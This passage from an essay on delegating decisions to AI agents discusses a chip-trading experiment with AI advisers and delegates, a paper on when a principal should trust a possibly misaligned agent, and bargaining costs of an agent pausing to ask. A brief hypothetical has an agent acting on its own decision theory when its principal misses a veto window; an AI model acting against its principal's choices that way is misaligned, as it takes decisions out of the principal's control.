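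People like to keep this control. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip was worth a different amount to each player, and players knew only their own values. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI system. An adviser recommended moves, a coach commented on moves the player had drafted, and a delegate made moves that the player could not veto. Players could choose to go without the help on any turn.

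| | Would choose it for another game | Change in the group's gains, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 |
| None | 21% | |

The changes are relative to an earlier study's groups, which had no AI and achieved 0.537 of the maximum. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant (*p* = 0.033), and it was not significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10).

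Zhu and colleagues think people filtered out the AI's better ideas. With the adviser, accepted trades that began with an AI proposal produced an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for trades that players proposed alone. But players asked for advice on only about 55% of their offers. They changed 29% of the offers the adviser suggested, and made them smaller more often than larger. Of the players who consulted the coach about an offer, only 30% then changed it.

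This explanation is incomplete. Offers that players made on their own also did better in the delegate games, at 3.11, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that some skilled players chose to play those games by hand. No one had told the participants that the AI played the game better than people, either. The experiment is modest evidence that handing choices back can lower a group's gains, and stronger evidence that people want the choices anyway. Neither finding concerns decision theory. A player who shrinks a profitable trade to keep it fair may be getting what they want, even though it lowers the score.

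### How much to delegate in the first place

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when a principal who is unsure about an agent should use it. The paper considers how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how close its values are to the principal's, and which decisions it can access (its "reach").

They prove that a principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if learning exactly what the agent believes and values would lead the principal to agree with the agent's ranking of the options. That condition is very strict, but delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can open only three boxes while Bob can open those and two better ones. Sensible choices earn an average of 0.67 per box from Alice's set and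 1.90 from Bob's. Alice gains by delegating even if Bob charges a fee, as long as it is less than the difference of 1.23.

Herrmann and colleagues assume that the principal and the agent both maximise expected utility, and they don't consider a disagreement between CDT and EDT. But their distinction still applies. A principal could not delegate every decision to an agent with a different decision theory, because the two would rank the options in Newcomb's problem differently even with the same beliefs and values. The principal could still delegate shopping. Suppose the agent saves $2 on each ordinary purchase. If it takes one box in a Newcomb problem for a CDT principal, the principal counts that as a $1,000 loss, so delegation is worthwhile as long as fewer than about one in 500 dealings is a Newcomb problem. If it takes both boxes for an EDT principal, the principal counts a $979,000 loss,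 so Newcomb problems must be rarer than about one in 490,000 dealings.

Herrmann and colleagues also suggest learning by trial and error whether an agent is worth using, at least when the stakes are low. This works well for flight prices but badly for a policy of refusing threats, because the threats that policy prevents leave no record.

### When asking fails

Sometimes an agent has no time to ask its principal. In the chip game, each player had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the AI took about 10.6 seconds of that to respond. Zhu and colleagues think this pushed people who used the adviser or the coach to make quick decisions of their own. The remaining 50 seconds or so may be enough to judge a trade of seven red chips for three green ones, but few people could form a view about Newcomb's problem that quickly.

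Zhu and colleagues suggest a "veto window", in which the agent announces what it will do and goes ahead unless the principal objects in time. This suits a busy principal, but the counterparty can't rely on the deal until the window closes. If the principal is asleep during the window, the agent still ends up acting on its own decision theory.

The question can also give away the principal's bargaining position. Suppose 30% of buyers would pay up to $400 for a bicycle and the rest up to $300, and the seller would accept $250. The seller mentions $380, listens to the reply and then makes one final offer. If every agent replies in the same way, the seller's two options come out like this:

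Final offer of $380: 0.3 × $130 = $39

Final offer of $300: $50

So the seller offers everyone $300. Suppose agents with a $300 limit refuse $380 at once, while agents with a $400 limit say they need to check with their principals. The seller can then keep the price at $380 for agents who say they need to check and offer $300 to those who refuse, which raises the seller's average gain to $74. Each principal with the higher limit pays $80 more because their agent said it needed to check.

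A threatener learns something similar from a pause, since an agent certain to refuse would have no reason to check. The agent can hide its reasons by pausing equally long over every offer and threat, but this slows all its dealings and still reveals that someone can overrule it.

An agent avoids most of these problems by asking before negotiations start. When the charity director sets up the agent, she could say whether she wants it to take into account what similar agents will do, and how large a loss it may risk by refusing a threat. At that point nobody is waiting for her answer, and no counterparty is watching for a pause. Her answer also expresses her ex ante intent, which an answer given in the middle of a deal usually would not. The agent would still need a default for cases neither of them had thought of.
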